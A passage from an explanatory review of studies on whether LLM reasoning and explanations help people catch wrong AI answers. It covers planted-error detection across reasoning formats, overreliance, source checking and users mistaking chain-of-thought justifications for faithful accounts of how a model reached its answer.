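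In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 50 participants read GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. The final answers were all correct, but the researchers had planted a single error in some of the texts. Participants found the planted error in 95.5% of plain step-by-step texts and in 57.1% of texts that began with a plan. They also reported errors in 19.2% of error-free texts with a plan, compared with 7.7% of the plain ones. They still slightly preferred the format with a plan (26% of votes to 22%).

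This is some evidence that people's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations they can check. However, the numbers are small, and the two false-alarm rates would fit 5 and 2 mistakes out of 26. Another popular format, which split each problem into smaller questions, revealed errors almost as well (90.5%) as plain steps but had the highest rate of false alarms. The study tested whether people notice faulty reasoning, but an explanation without faults could still leave out what decided the answer.

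### When checking is easy

Explanations can also make people rely less on wrong answers. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that this happens when an explanation makes the answer easy to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* cites their work to support the claim that users verify an answer only when the effort is low enough. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), designs that force people to think before accepting an answer may also reduce overreliance, but they require more effort from users.

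In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to accept an answer when its explanation contradicted itself, a flaw that readers can easily spot without outside knowledge. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had this flaw. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Some of this difference could come from the questions themselves, since only three had contradictory explanations.

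Participants could check answers through links to sources, but 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, but people who were already suspicious may have been more likely to click. The sources were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* warns that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support the answer.

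An explanation can also make an answer easier to check by including the case against it. In the exam experiment, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments for and against. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot, people were less inclined to accept wrong answers about beer reviews when the explanation highlighted words for both verdicts instead of only the predicted one. One review began with praise and ended with criticism, and a reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop reading there. In the main study, an adaptive version that explained the alternative only when the AI was unsure did not significantly improve accuracy.

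Some of the favourable evidence doesn't show that people checked anything. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trustworthiness with and without a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning improved their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. If most of the reasoning pointed to the right answer, people could have improved this much just by believing it.

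People can also verify an answer without learning whether its explanation is accurate. The refused applicant can easily confirm from her payslip that her income is as low as stated in the letter, but she can't learn from it that her postcode mattered more. Making answers easy to check can therefore reduce reliance on wrong answers without correcting people's mistaken beliefs about the reasons for correct ones.

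### Specialists and beginners

Experience with AI helps people resist wrong AI answers with some types of explanation but not others. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people switched from their own answer to the AI's when the AI was wrong. With text explanations, people without AI experience did so 73.3% of the time and people with experience 36.9%. Bar charts misled the experienced group most often, at 59.0%. Again, these figures cover wrong answers, not unfaithful explanations.

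Kim and colleagues made some of the few observations of what people believe about a model's reasons. Before their main experiment, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them to think aloud. Nine treated its explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, especially when it worked step by step or cited sources. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected this. One thought training had taught ChatGPT to write text that looks like an explanation because users find such text useful. The sample is tiny, but the nine people mistook a justification of an answer for an account of how ChatGPT had reached it.

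People who know how to build models can still misuse the tools that explain them. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues observed and surveyed data scientists who used two interpretability tools, and found that they often trusted the tools too much. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed. One tool was SHAP, and the other was a model that adds up separate contributions, like the bank's. That model's charts show its contributions exactly, so people's misunderstandings of them can't have come from an unfaithful method.

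Researchers may make a similar mistake with chains of thought, which about a quarter of the papers in Barez and colleagues' count treat as a way to understand the model. The count doesn't measure what the researchers believe. Some may know that the text can be unfaithful and use it because they have nothing better, while others may take it at face value, but readers see the same claim either way.
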